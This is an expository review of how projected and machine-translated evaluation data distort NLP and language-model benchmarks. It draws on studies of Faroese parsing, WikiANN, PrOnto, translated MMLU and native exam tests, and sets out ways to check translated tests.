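A treebank is a corpus in which every sentence has a dependency tree, and a synthetic treebank is one whose trees come from a program. *Multi-source synthetic treebank creation for improved cross-lingual dependency parsing* (Tyers, Sheyanova and colleagues, 2018) describes one for Faroese, which has about 66,000 speakers. A rule-based system translated 28,862 sentences from the Faroese Wikipedia into Norwegian Bokmål, and then from Bokmål into Norwegian Nynorsk, Danish and Swedish. Existing parsers produced trees for the translations, and a program used word alignments to copy those trees to the Faroese sentences.

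Each Faroese sentence could therefore have up to four trees. Each tree counted as one vote for every link it contained between a head and a dependent, and an algorithm chose the valid tree whose links had the most votes in total. The relation labels were then also chosen by vote. For "Maja býr nú í Malmø" (Maja now lives in Malmø), the Swedish parser labelled the word for "now" as an object, but the other three parsers outvoted it.

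The parser learned from native Faroese sentences, because the translation ran from Faroese into the other languages, and only its labels came from those languages. Tyers and colleagues tested it on 1,208 sentences from Faroese Wikipedia. They checked the tags by hand, and Tyers drew every tree in discussion with a native speaker.

| Source of the training trees | Tagging score | UAS | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
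| Swedish | 73.06 | 65.66 | 58.53 |
| Danish | 74.76 | 68.74 | 59.84 |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 72.93 | 70.62 | 62.27 |
| Norwegian Bokmål | 74.89 | 72.04 | 63.95 |
| Vote of all four | 74.49 | 72.90 | 64.43 |
| Best parser without projection | 51.30 | 27.76 | 18.93 |

The LAS of 64.43 is a fair estimate of how well the parser handles Faroese encyclopedia text. However, the training and test sentences came from the same collection, so the training data may have included some test sentences, together with their projected trees.

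The comparison in the last row makes projection look more valuable than it is. That parser was trained only on the tags and grammatical features in a Nynorsk treebank, not the words, and about half of its Faroese tags were wrong. With correct tags, this kind of parser can do far better. Rasooli and Collins (2016), in *Cross-Lingual Syntactic Transfer with Limited Resources*, improved one by training it on its own output, and it reached an average LAS of 63.9 across seven European languages. Their full method, which used translations of the Bible, reached 73.9, with a UAS of 80.3. They tested on hand-made trees, but also gave the parser hand-made tags, which would not be available for new text.

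A native test stays useful when the training method changes. Barry, Wagner and Foster (2019), in *Cross-lingual Parsing with Polyglot Training and Multi-treebank Learning*, repeated the Faroese experiment with a different parser and raised the LAS from 64.4 to 68.0. Their best method, which trained on all the projected treebanks together, reached 71.5. (An earlier system had scored only 49.4, but it had to find the boundaries of words and sentences itself.)

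With the stronger parser, voting no longer gave the best result. Training on the trees from Nynorsk alone gave a LAS of 70.3, compared with 68.0 for the voted trees. Part of the gap arose because voting left only about half as many sentences, but with the same sentences Nynorsk still led by 68.7 to 68.0. A test set labelled by the vote could have hidden this result, since a parser trained on voted trees would probably repeat more of the vote's mistakes.

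Tiedemann (2017), in *Cross-Lingual Dependency Parsing for Closely Related Languages*, trained parsers for three languages. For Slovak and Norwegian, he machine-translated existing treebanks and projected their trees onto the translations. For Croatian, he ran a parser on Slovenian film subtitles and projected its trees onto the Croatian versions, a method that had worked better in development. He tested the parsers on hand-labelled native treebanks and compared them with parsers trained on hand-labelled text in the same language.

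| Language tested | Source language | UAS: projected / hand-labelled training | LAS: projected / hand-labelled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovak | Czech | 82.87 / 78.73 | 73.14 / 71.41 |
| Norwegian | Danish and Swedish | 76.77 / 85.59 | 68.60 / 81.77 |
| Croatian | Slovenian | 69.57 / 80.16 | 57.98 / 73.37 |

For Slovak, the parser projected from Czech beat the one trained on hand-labelled Slovak, probably because the Czech treebank is much larger and the languages are very similar. The result is convincing because the test data was Slovak. A test set projected from Czech would have favoured the projected parser even if it were no better.

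Native tests still penalise some choices that are not mistakes about the language. Written Danish is very close to Norwegian Bokmål, but Swedish was the better source for parsing Norwegian in Tiedemann's experiments, with a LAS of up to 66.3 in the basic comparison against 58.4 for Danish. He suspected that the Danish treebank follows different labelling conventions. A parser that learns those conventions loses points on a Norwegian test even where its analysis of the sentence is sound.

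Such differences should affect LAS more than UAS, since they often concern the name of a relation. In Croatian, the projected parser's LAS was 11.6 points below its UAS, compared with 6.8 points for the parser trained on Croatian. But Tiedemann doubted that conventions fully explain the larger gap, because a competing team working with the same languages had a gap of only 9.0 points.

### Words missing from translated training text

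When the training text is a translation, a native test also contains words that rarely or never appear in that text. García-Ferrero, Agerri and Rigau (2022), in *Model and Data Transfer for Cross-Lingual Sequence Labelling in Zero-Resource Settings*, measured the effect on restaurant reviews. The task was to mark the words that name what the reviewer is judging, such as "sushi" in "Serves really good sushi". They tested the largest version of XLM-R on native Spanish reviews labelled by hand. For translate-train and translate-test, they projected the labels along word alignments.

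| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Gold training (hand-labelled Spanish reviews) | 83.6 |
| Zero-shot | 79.3 |
| Translate-train | 73.7 |
| Translate-test | 64.0 |

Errors in the projected labels explain little of the gap between translate-train and zero-shot. When annotators placed the labels on the translated reviews by hand, F1 rose only to 75.1, still 4.2 points below zero-shot. Changing the translation system also made little difference, with scores between 73.7 and 75.6.

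García-Ferrero and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to differences between translated wording and native usage. They counted how often some Spanish words appeared as labelled targets in the native and translated training sets:

| Spanish word | English equivalent in the reviews | Native reviews | Translated reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| servicio | service | 229 | 133 |
| trato | service | 54 | 0 |
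| atención | service | 35 | 0 |
| sitio | place | 41 | 2 |
| lugar | place | 19 | 91 |

"Servicio" and "lugar" are correct translations, but Spanish reviewers also write "trato" and "sitio", which the translation system almost never produced. In the test, the translate-train model missed 5 of the 19 targets containing "trato". The zero-shot model missed one, and the model trained on native reviews missed none.

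These words illustrate the explanation but account for only part of the loss. The test has 284 labelled occurrences of the seven Spanish words that the researchers list for this task. Translate-train missed 19 of them and zero-shot missed 13, a difference of about 2 percentage points, while their F1 scores differ by 5.6. The rest of the gap must come from other missed words or from words that the model marked by mistake.

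A machine-translated Spanish test would probably have hidden the weakness. Like the training text, it would have used "servicio" and "lugar" almost everywhere, so a model that did not recognise "trato" would not have scored lower.

The same experiments with names gave more mixed results. In Spanish, F1 was 88.9 with gold training, 79.5 zero-shot, 70.9 with translate-train and 74.0 with translate-test. Alignment clearly caused errors here, as the alignment programs often missed the small words in long names such as "Consejo General de la Arquitectura Técnica de España". The translate-train model failed to label 264 of the 450 occurrences of "de" inside names, while the zero-shot model missed 90.

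Labelling conventions also affected the results. Spanish annotators labelled "Gobierno" (government) as an organisation, while English annotators left "Government" unlabelled. The zero-shot model missed 64 of the 80 occurrences, and the model trained on Spanish labels missed none.

Which method scored higher also depended on the model. With multilingual BERT, an older and weaker model, translate-train beat zero-shot on Russian reviews by 62.9 to 53.8. Label projection has improved since 2022, as García-Ferrero and colleagues' own T-Projection showed a year later, but better label placement would not add the word "trato" to the training text.

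### What a projected test would get wrong

In *Building Named Entity Recognition Taggers via Parallel Corpora* (2018), Agerri, Chung and colleagues measured how good a projected test set can be under very favourable conditions. They used 800 sentences from the European Parliament in English, German, Italian and Spanish, in which people had labelled the names. They projected the labels from three languages onto the fourth, keeping a label only if all three agreed, and compared the result with the hand-made labels in the fourth language.

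The F1 scores were 97.3 for Spanish, 96.0 for English, 94.2 for German and 93.5 for Italian. F1 is the same whichever set of labels counts as the reference, so a tagger that labelled every German name exactly as the annotators did would score 94.2 on the projected German test.

Few projected tests come close to these conditions, because a language that needs a projected test rarely has hand-labelled translations in three other languages. When taggers supplied the labels, Agerri and colleagues trained new taggers on the projected labels, and the new taggers scored between 62 and 71 on the hand-labelled sentences. These scores also reflect the new taggers' errors, so they don't directly measure the accuracy of the projected labels.

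English data give an idea of how inaccurate other automatic labels can be. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) compares several sets of name labels with clean ones. On the NoiseBench dataset, F1 was 94.3 for experts' labels, 84.4 for crowd workers' labels and 67.8 for "distant" labels, which programs typically produce by looking names up in a database. About two-thirds of the errors in the distant labels were missed names. A system scored against such labels would lose points each time it correctly found one of those names.

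### WikiANN

The best-known multilingual test of this kind is WikiANN, which labels people, places and organisations in 282 languages. Its makers transferred labels from English to the other languages through the links between Wikipedia articles on the same subject, then extended them with further automatic steps. They called the result a "silver standard", but researchers have often used it as an ordinary benchmark, and the XTREME collection includes it.

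Lignos, Holley and colleagues (2022) object in *Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages* that a score on WikiANN measures only how closely a model replicates the automatic labelling. Even in the English part, they found "If I were a boy" labelled as an organisation, "were promoted" as a place and "a twelve-year-old passenger was found alive" as a person. They identified hundreds of such cases, though these could be less than 1% of the English data.

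Much of the text is also unlike ordinary writing. In Yoruba, 2,285 of the 3,438 "sentences" contain only a single name. In these, a system has to choose the type of name but hardly has to find it.

Lignos and colleagues also added WikiANN to the hand-labelled training data for seven African languages, and average F1 on hand-labelled tests fell by 0.49 points. They take this as a sign that WikiANN's labels are very noisy. The drop is weaker evidence than the examples, because short Wikipedia fragments might not help a model label news articles even if every label were right.

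In *Developing a Named Entity Recognition Dataset for Tagalog*, Miranda (2023) relabelled the Tagalog test set of WikiANN by hand and compared the new labels with the original ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, F1 was 67.95 for people, 35.17 for places and 0.59 for organisations. A system that agreed perfectly with Miranda about organisations would score 0.59 on the original test, and a high score on that category would mean that the system had learned WikiANN's errors.

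Miranda also trained models on WikiANN and tested them on his own hand-labelled news corpus, where they scored between 20 and 31. Models trained on the news corpus scored between 30 and 59 on the relabelled WikiANN test. He attributes the difference to better training labels, but the two groups were tested on different texts, which could explain part of the difference.

The Tagalog result can't be applied to all 282 languages, but it shows that an average over many WikiANN languages may combine usable tests with nearly meaningless ones. Politov and colleagues' comparison of projection with a multilingual model on 39 XTREME languages has this weakness, because XTREME's name labels come from WikiANN.

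Some newer datasets include quality estimates. For *FiNERweb* (2025), a language model graded the name labels from 0 to 5, once for whether the types were right and once for whether any important names were missing. These grades are more informative than no check, but the grader is also a program and may miss the same names as the one that made the labels.

### PrOnto

*PrOnto* (Gessler, 2023) provides tests for 859 languages, built from 1,051 translations of the New Testament. The labels come from OntoNotes, which includes a hand-annotated, easy-to-read English version of the text. Because nearly all translations number the verses the same way, Gessler could copy labels from verse to verse without aligning words.

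This works only for properties of a whole verse. One of the five tasks is to count certain mentions of people and things, and another is to decide whether the subject of the first sentence contains a proper noun. A third is to classify that sentence as a statement, a question or a command. The other two use pairs of verses. One is to decide whether both verses contain a verb in the same sense, and the other is to decide whether the verb has the same number of arguments in both.

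Gessler checked a sample of the Hindi labels for three tasks:

| Task | Items checked | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, question or command | 100 | 95 |
| Same verb sense | 50 | 30 |
| Same number of arguments | 50 | 29 |

Labels for sentence type carry over well, though always choosing the most common label would have been right for 86 of the 100 items. The verb tasks suffer because the English version is a loose translation. In one verse, the English warns readers not to let other people's filthy lives "rub off on you", while the Hindi refers to clothes soiled by the body. The English label for "rub" therefore has no matching word in the Hindi.

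For the other two tasks, Gessler compared the Hindi labels with labels derived from an automatic parser. They agreed on 81.0% of the proper-noun items and 51.7% of the counts, compared with 50% and 25% for random labels. The proper-noun result is less impressive than it looks, because always giving the more common answer was right 70–78% of the time in the other translations Gessler tested.

Since only about 60% of the verb labels were correct, Gessler suggests that a good score on those tasks is probably not much above 60–70%. Yet multilingual BERT scored 79.7% on the same-sense task in Japanese. Of the 20 faulty Hindi items in that task, 14 had a first verse that did not contain the verb sense in question, and 6 had the wrong answer. A perfect system that guessed on those 14 would score about 74%.

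A score of nearly 80% could mean that the Japanese labels are better than the Hindi ones. The Hindi sample is also small, so the true share of correct labels could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 72%. But the models were trained on labels projected the same way as the test labels, so BERT may also have learned to reproduce some of the errors.

Gessler's English results show how much the choice of translation matters. Multilingual BERT scored 96.1% on the same-sense task with the English version that the labels came from, but 79.1% with the Webster Bible, a light revision of the King James Version. The different translation and the older English could both have contributed to the 17-point drop. The Japanese score of 79.7% is therefore not evidence that the model handles Japanese worse than English.

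XLM-R scored about 50% on this task in every language, including English. Gessler tentatively suggests that this is because the BERT models had already been trained on sentence pairs and XLM-R had not. Anyone who saw only the Japanese scores could mistake this result for a weakness in Japanese.

### Gold labels on translated sentences

Parallel Universal Dependencies (PUD) contains the same 1,000 news and Wikipedia sentences in many languages, with gold trees for each version rather than projected labels. Most of the sentences were originally written in English, so a parser's score on PUD in other languages mainly measures how well it parses translations.

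Translated sentences could be easier to parse than native ones if translators choose plainer constructions, and a parser trained on English trees could benefit from word order that stays close to English. A parser trained on native text could make more errors on the same sentences. Comparing its scores on PUD and on a native treebank would not isolate the effect of translation, because the two treebanks also differ in topic, sentence length and annotators. A small part of PUD was first written in German, French, Italian or Spanish. It would be better to test a German parser separately on the original German sentences and the translated ones, if the two groups had similar topics and lengths.

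In *Universal NER v2* (Blevins, Mayhew and colleagues, 2026), volunteers labelled the names in four more versions of PUD. The results show why translated sentences need their own labels.

| Language | Names in the same 1,000 sentences | Share that are organisations | Annotators' agreement on organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 1,008 | 20.8% | 0.840 |
| Indonesian | 1,110 | 16.1% | 0.590 |
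| Japanese | 1,150 | 16.9% | 0.769 |
| Korean | 1,172 | 24.7% | 0.443 |

The Korean version has 164 more labelled names than the Czech one, so labels copied from either language would not match the annotation of the other. Some of the difference comes from the annotators rather than the languages. They often disagreed about whether a phrase such as "the White House" names a place or an organisation, and they agreed least in Korean. Agreement was measured on only 5–12% of each version.

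Blevins and colleagues then gave three language models the annotators' guidelines and compared their labels with a human annotator's on selected native and translated datasets. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with an average F1 of 0.497, ahead of GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Agreement between human annotators was 0.741, a more realistic target than 1. The models date from 2025 and the team did not try to improve the prompt, so newer models may well come closer to human agreement.

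## Does a high score on a translated test show ability in the language?

A high score on a translated knowledge test shows that a model understands the language well enough to answer questions on the test's subjects. It doesn't show how much the model knows about the places where people speak the language. Translated tests are a fairly good substitute for native ones that cover similar subjects, such as medicine or mathematics, but there is much weaker evidence that they can replace native tests of local facts.

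### What a translated knowledge test measures

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Ingimundarson and colleagues trace this concept from psychology to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. A translated test can have low construct validity and still have proxy validity, which means it leads to the same conclusions as a native test. If a Danish translation of MMLU and a set of Danish school exams rank ten models identically, the translation is a good proxy for the exams. But if both rankings mainly reflect the models' size, neither is good evidence of their ability in Danish.

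A knowledge question in Danish can require command of Danish, general knowledge that is the same everywhere, and knowledge of a particular place. A question about the boiling point of water requires Danish and general knowledge, while one about who may vote in Danish elections requires Danish and knowledge of Denmark. A test on US law translated into flawless Danish tests both Danish and knowledge of US law. A Danish lawyer could fail it, while a model that learned US law from English text could pass with mediocre Danish.

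Singh and colleagues measured how much of MMLU depends on culture or place. They sampled 50 questions from each of its 57 subjects, and at least three people judged each question. About 28% required knowledge of a culture, a region or an English dialect. The team calls these "culturally sensitive" and the rest "culturally agnostic". Of the questions tied to one region, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. Humanities subjects had the most culturally sensitive questions (68%), while science and mathematics had very few (about 3%).

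The 28% is an average over subjects, and the share in the full test may differ because MMLU has many more questions on some subjects than on others. The category also includes most of the philosophy questions, many of which a Danish or Spanish student might meet at school, so 28% is not the share of questions that are foreign to speakers of another European language.

### Seven native tests and translated MMLU

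*Gold vs. Translation* directly tests whether translated tests are a valid proxy for native ones. The researchers gave 29 models, with 0.36 to 123 billion parameters, native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages and about 2,800 MMLU questions translated into each language by DeepL. Pairing each native test with the translated MMLU in the same language gives seven pairs, because Swedish and Estonian each have two native tests.

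The team compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which looks at every possible pair of models and checks whether both tests put the same one ahead:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and unrelated rankings have a tau of about 0. The study uses a version of tau that adjusts for ties. The table shows the results, along with the share of culturally sensitive questions in each native test. GPT-5.2 labelled these questions, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators on 91% of a sample of 500.

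| Native test | Questions | Culturally sensitive | Tau (95% interval) | Top five models in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish entrance and licensing exams) | 545 | 14% | .89 (.78–.96) | 5 |
| Exam-ET (Estonian school exams) | 1,614 | 45% | .88 (.78–.96) | 5 |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian exams) | 534 | 69% | .87 (.79–.93) | 5 |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian broadcaster's quizzes) | 3,600 | 86% | .85 (.76–.92) | 4 |
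| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 668 | 95% | .82 (.73–.90) | 3 |
| INCLUDE (Estonian exams) | 224 | 17% | .72 (.58–.83) | 3 |
| SwedishFacts (people and events in Sweden) | 1,292 | 98% | .51 (.25–.74) | 3 |

The 29 models form 406 pairs. A tau of .89 means the two tests rank roughly 22 of those pairs in opposite order, while a tau of .51 means they do so for about 100.

Two tests whose rankings correlate with a tau of .89 can still disagree about which models are best. Skolprov and translated MMLU have the same five models at the top, but their top threes share only one model, the smallest overlap possible when the top five match. Skolprov has only 545 questions, so chance may explain part of this. Still, a developer looking for the best model for Swedish could choose a different one depending on the test.

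High agreement is also easy to achieve when the models vary so widely, because strong models do well on almost any test. The study sorts its models into four size groups, with 7, 8, 7 and 7 models. If every model beat all the models in smaller groups on two tests, but the order within each group was random, the tests would agree on all 315 pairs of models from different groups. Agreements and disagreements among the other 91 pairs would cancel out on average, giving a tau of 315/406, or .78. Real models do not follow size so strictly, but the example shows that a tau of about .8 is possible even if the tests have little in common beyond favouring large models.

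### What the translated score adds

The team therefore checked whether the translated score helps to predict the native score once a model's size and reading ability are known. They measured reading ability with Belebele in the same language and fitted two equations:

native score = *a* + *b*₁ × log(size) + *b*₂ × reading score

native score = *a* + *b*₁ × log(size) + *b*₂ × reading score + *b*₃ × translated MMLU score

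These regressions are nested because the longer equation contains every term in the shorter one. If the longer equation predicts native scores clearly better, translated MMLU scores contain information that size and reading ability do not.

For Skolprov, size and reading account for 85.6% of the variation in the models' scores. Adding translated MMLU raises this to 98.4%, so translated MMLU explains about 89% of the remaining variation. The fourth column of the table gives this share for each test, calculated from the study's partial correlations.

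| Native test | Size and reading | With translated MMLU | Share of the remainder explained | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | 85.6% | 98.4% | 89% | robust |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | 89.0% | 96.5% | 69% | robust |
| NRK-Quiz | 93.4% | 97.5% | 62% | robust |
| Exam-ET | 95.4% | 97.9% | 53% | robust |
| INCLUDE, Estonian | 81.8% | 87.7% | 32% | marginal |
| Danish citizenship and residence | 95.1% | 96.0% | 18% | marginal |
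| SwedishFacts | 35.3% | 38.8% | 5% | null |

The researchers call a result robust if the improvement is statistically significant, the 95% interval for *b*₃ excludes zero, and the effect stays positive and significant when they leave out any one of the 17 model families. A marginal result is significant overall but fails another condition. For example, leaving out any one of the Llama, Qwen or Cohere families makes the Danish result lose significance.

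Translated MMLU added most for Skolprov, probably because the two tests cover similar subjects. Of Skolprov's 545 questions, 340 come from licensing exams for doctors, dentists, audiologists and pharmacists, and another 125 from a mathematics and physics test. Anatomy and algebra differ little between Sweden and the United States. But the share of culturally sensitive questions does not determine the result. The result was robust for the Norwegian quizzes, which have many such questions, and marginal for the Estonian part of INCLUDE, which has few. The Estonian result may be marginal partly because that test has only 224 questions, which makes its scores less precise.

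When the team added a model's English MMLU score to both equations, translated MMLU still improved the prediction significantly for six of the seven tests. This suggests that the translated version provides information beyond the English score about how well a model can use its knowledge in the other language, though the researchers warn that it does not isolate a pure language effect.

Belebele, itself a translation from English, is also an imperfect control for reading ability. If it does not measure some of a model's ability in Swedish, for example, the regression may attribute the effect of that ability to translated MMLU.

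The regressions also don't test whether the scores themselves are accurate. If the translation raised every model's score by 10 points, *a* would change but the predictions would be just as good. A robust result therefore supports comparisons between models, but it doesn't mean that 70% on the translated test corresponds to 70% on the native one.

### Why the SwedishFacts result is ambiguous

SwedishFacts differs from MMLU in content and format. It covers Swedish people and events, and it is the only one of the native tests that is open-ended, so a model has to write the answer instead of choosing one. A model might recognise a Swedish politician's name among four options but be unable to recall it without them. MMLU and Belebele are multiple-choice tests, so neither would measure that difference.

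The other tests with mostly local content give mixed evidence. Translated MMLU added little for the Danish citizenship and residence tests, which are multiple-choice, so local content alone may be enough to weaken a translated proxy. But it added much more for the Norwegian quizzes, which are also multiple-choice and mostly about Norway. Retesting the same models on the SwedishFacts questions with four answer options would show how much the format matters.

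Translated MMLU may still help predict knowledge of Sweden despite the null result, because a study of 29 models could miss a modest effect. When the researchers added the English score, the improvement was still not significant (*p* = .092), but the 95% interval for *b*₃ no longer included zero.

### Rankings on culturally sensitive questions

Singh and colleagues conclude that culturally sensitive questions distort model rankings. They ranked 14 models on their whole sample of MMLU questions, then on the culturally agnostic and culturally sensitive questions separately. On average across languages, 3.4 models changed rank on the agnostic questions, by a total of 3.7 places, and 5.7 models changed rank on the sensitive questions, by a total of 7.3 places.

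This comparison makes the agnostic ranking look more stable than it is, because agnostic questions make up 72% of the whole sample. The two sets also cover different subjects. Humanities account for 56% of the sensitive questions and 10% of the agnostic ones, while science and mathematics account for 3% of the sensitive questions and 45% of the agnostic ones. A model that is better at history than at physics would rank higher on the sensitive questions even if culture had no effect.

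The shifts are also fairly small. Moving 14 models by a total of 7.3 places corresponds to a tau of about .84 to .92. *Gold vs. Translation* found values of .91 to .94 when it compared rankings on equal numbers of sensitive and agnostic MMLU questions. The two studies' results therefore agree more closely than their conclusions suggest. However, most of MMLU's culturally sensitive questions concern the United States and other Western countries, so stable rankings on them do not show which model knows most about Lithuania or Ghana.

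### Scores in individual languages

A translated test can rank models correctly and still mismeasure how well they do in a particular language. In *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) measured this with 500 questions on local topics in each of 31 languages. They took passages from each language's most visited Wikipedia pages, removed topics known worldwide, such as YouTube, and had native speakers write questions with short answers. Human translators then put the English questions into the other 30 languages.

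The locality effect is the difference between a model's score on the local questions in a language and its score on the translated English questions in the same language. It reached 22 points for GPT-4o, 21 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 17 for Llama 3.1 405B. Models scored higher on the local questions in some languages and on the translated ones in others, so the differences largely cancel out when averaged over languages. The average was no more than about 1 point for nine of the 11 models.

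Each of these scores is based on 250 questions, so a difference of up to about 8 points could easily be chance, but a 22-point difference is too large for that. The locality effect may still partly reflect how hard each group of writers made its questions, as well as the models' local knowledge. Tagalog had the second-highest average score on the local questions, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that its writers asked easier questions.

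The 11 models ranked in the same order on local and translated questions. This is weaker evidence for translated tests than it seems, because the models' average scores on local questions ranged from 2.5% to 34.4%, and some chat models lost points by refusing to answer or ignoring the required format. The top three were also within half a point of each other, so they kept their order partly by luck.

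The ranking of languages changed much more. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two rankings of languages from easiest to hardest had a correlation of only .54. A developer who relied on translated questions could therefore choose the wrong languages to improve. Hupkes and Bogoychev consider translated data reasonable for comparing models on average, but less suitable for that decision.

### Do translated tests agree with human judgements?

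Researchers can also compare a test's ranking of models with a human ranking. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for 30 models in five languages, using human rankings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. The table shows how strongly each Chinese test's ranking correlated with the human one.

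| Test in Chinese | Origin | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM (school arithmetic) | translated | .855 |
| ARC (school science) | translated | .818 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | native | .682 |
| Global-MMLU | translated | .487 |
| MMLU | translated | .473 |
| XNLI (inference) | translated | .233 |
| XQuAD (reading questions) | translated | .110 |

Wu and colleagues report correlations of .68 for localised tests and .47 for translated ones. The numbers are correct, but they come from one language and one native test. The comparison of CMMLU with the two versions of MMLU favours the native test, and all three consist mainly of exam questions. With 30 models, however, a correlation of .47 has a 95% interval of roughly .1 to .7, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

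The table also shows that two translated tests, ARC and MGSM, agree more closely with human judgments than CMMLU, a native test, so native tests are not always better by this measure. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends less on language, so translation does less harm to science and arithmetic questions.

Agreement with human votes is not direct evidence of ability in Chinese either. Writing requests were the most common in the user data that Wu and colleagues examined, and voters may reward helpfulness or style. MGSM had the highest correlation with the votes, although its arithmetic problems need only simple Chinese. The votes may therefore mostly reflect the models' general ability, which would also explain much of the agreement between translated and native rankings.

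### What native tests give up

Native tests lack the main advantage of translated ones for comparing languages, which is that every language gets the same questions.

TyDi QA, a question-answering test, avoids translation because its makers collected the questions separately in each language. Hupkes and Bogoychev point out that the makers did not deliberately choose local topics, and that the test covers fewer languages than the common translated tests. A question written in Finnish can still be about something known everywhere, so writing questions in the language is not enough to test local knowledge.

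For *INCLUDE*, Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) collected 197,243 multiple-choice questions in 44 languages from existing school and university exams, professional certifications, and local tests such as those for driving licences. About 60% were newly collected, and the rest came from earlier datasets. Native speakers compared the new questions with the original documents, corrected text-extraction errors, and removed questions that depended on pictures or tables.

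With this method, INCLUDE's questions don't match across languages. Subjects and difficulty vary between languages, and also between exam sources within a language. The mix of subjects can greatly affect a model's overall score. In Persian, GPT-4o scored 43% on professional certification exams but over 66% on geography and sociology. It would score about 45% on a test with 90% certification questions and 10% geography questions, and about 64% with the proportions reversed. The same problem makes it hard to interpret the gap between some models' Chinese scores on translated MMLU and on INCLUDE.

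Local knowledge is also hard to study within INCLUDE. Questions that do not depend on a region were among the hardest, because many involve mathematics or chemistry. History allows a fairer comparison, since some exams cover national history and others world history. GPT-4o did better on world history than on national history in every language with both kinds of exam except Telugu. This suggests that the model lacks local knowledge, though the national exams could also be harder.

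Questions originally written in the language can still be scored wrongly. When Romanou and colleagues raised the limit on GPT-4o's answers from 50 to 512 tokens (word pieces), its score in Uzbek rose by 17.2 points. The model often explained the context first, so the shorter limit cut it off before it gave its answer.

### The same question in two languages

Asking a model the same question in its original language and in English can help separate its ability in the language from its knowledge of the subject. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) did this in *INCLUDE-2.0* with over 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages. GPT-5.5 translated every question into English and sorted them by how they depend on place. "Region-agnostic" questions have the same answer everywhere. "Region-embedded" questions concern local facts found mainly in local sources, such as traditional instruments or lesser-known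 historical figures. The table shows accuracy in the original language and in English for four of the models.

| Model | Region-agnostic: original / English | Region-embedded: original / English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1% / 75.5% | 75.2% / 63.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% / 76.0% | 72.5% / 63.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.9% / 72.1% | 57.0% / 51.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5% / 53.8% | 29.5% / 35.4% |

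Llama 3.1 8B scored 16 points higher on region-agnostic questions when they were in English, so poor command of the other languages must account for many of its errors. On region-embedded questions, its score rose by only 6 points, to 35%, which suggests that it also lacks most of the local knowledge.

Gemini and GPT-5.5 scored higher in the original language than in English translation, especially on region-embedded questions. Errors in the English translations, which nobody fully checked, probably explain some of this gap. Gemini's 5.6-point loss on region-agnostic questions, which do not depend on place, is hard to explain otherwise. After subtracting each model's loss on region-agnostic questions, both models still lose about 6 points on region-embedded ones. Strong models may therefore recall local facts more easily in the local language, as most models in MultiLoKo did. But local terms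 are also harder to translate, so translation errors could account for some of the remaining gap.

The models as a group did no better than guessing, in either language, on 13.6% of the questions about region-specific facts. Romanou and colleagues interpret these as gaps in the models' knowledge and found especially high shares of such questions for Ghana and Nigeria. Wrong answer keys would produce the same pattern, so people who know the two countries should check those questions before anyone uses them as evidence of such gaps.

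## How can a translated or projected test be checked and repaired?

The most dependable way to judge a translated test is to have native speakers compare a random sample of its items with the English originals. Programs and language models can then search the rest for faults, although they miss some errors and flag many sound passages. For a projected corpus, people should correct the test labels before the training labels, because every later comparison depends on the test labels.

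| Check, in working order | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Match items, options and answer keys with the English | empty or repeated options, missing items, shifted keys | errors of meaning |
| Have native speakers read a random sample | the error rate, and errors of every kind | most individual faults outside the sample |
| Run automatic error detection | many mistranslations across the whole test | small errors, some omissions and untranslated text |
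| Compare each item with its English result | faults that make models fail | faults that make items easier |
| Score a native test alongside | effects that no single item reveals | the cause of any difference |

### Matching the files

Thellmann and colleagues checked whether every EU20 item had its right answer in the same position as in English, contained no empty fields, belonged to the same part of the test and existed in all 20 languages. Besides the empty HellaSwag options, they found that the German version lacked 63 of about 10,000 items and the Spanish, French and Italian versions lacked four each. Gaps this small barely change a German score, but an average over all languages combines scores on slightly different sets of questions.

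A few more rules would catch other known faults. Searching for identical options would find the Slovene item that offers "not wrong, not wrong" twice, comparing lengths would find the Icelandic item that repeats "gös" 399 times, and comparing numbers would flag the Danish problem in which 2 miles became 3 km. The organisers of WMT26 (2026), an annual machine translation conference, suggest length ratios, language identification and file checks as simple ways to detect faulty translations.

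Matching answer keys are weak evidence that two items ask the same question. Lin and colleagues noticed two mismatched items in MMMLU because their right answers were in different positions. With four options, about a quarter of mismatched pairs would have the right answer in the same position by chance, so comparing keys would miss them.

### Reading a random sample

Suppose native speakers read 100 randomly chosen items and find 20 faulty. The 95% margin of error is roughly

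1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

where *p* is the share of faulty items in the sample and *n* is the number of items read. In this case it is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 7.8 percentage points, so the true rate is roughly 12 to 28%. If the readers found the same share in 400 items, the range would narrow to 16–24%. The size of the test hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it.

When the readers find no faults, the formula wrongly gives a margin of zero. The true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, or 3% after 100 items.

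Checking some items from every subject is safer than reading only the first 100, because test files often group questions by subject. A fault may also affect only one subject, as may have happened with MMMLU's history questions.

The number of errors found depends greatly on who annotates the translation. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2025), expert annotators found 90% of the errors that the standard WMT annotators had marked, but the standard annotators had found only 21% of the errors that the experts marked. Even experts disagree about details. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared people's annotations of long passages and found that when one annotator judged a passage free of errors, the others seldom agreed (F1 of 0.10).

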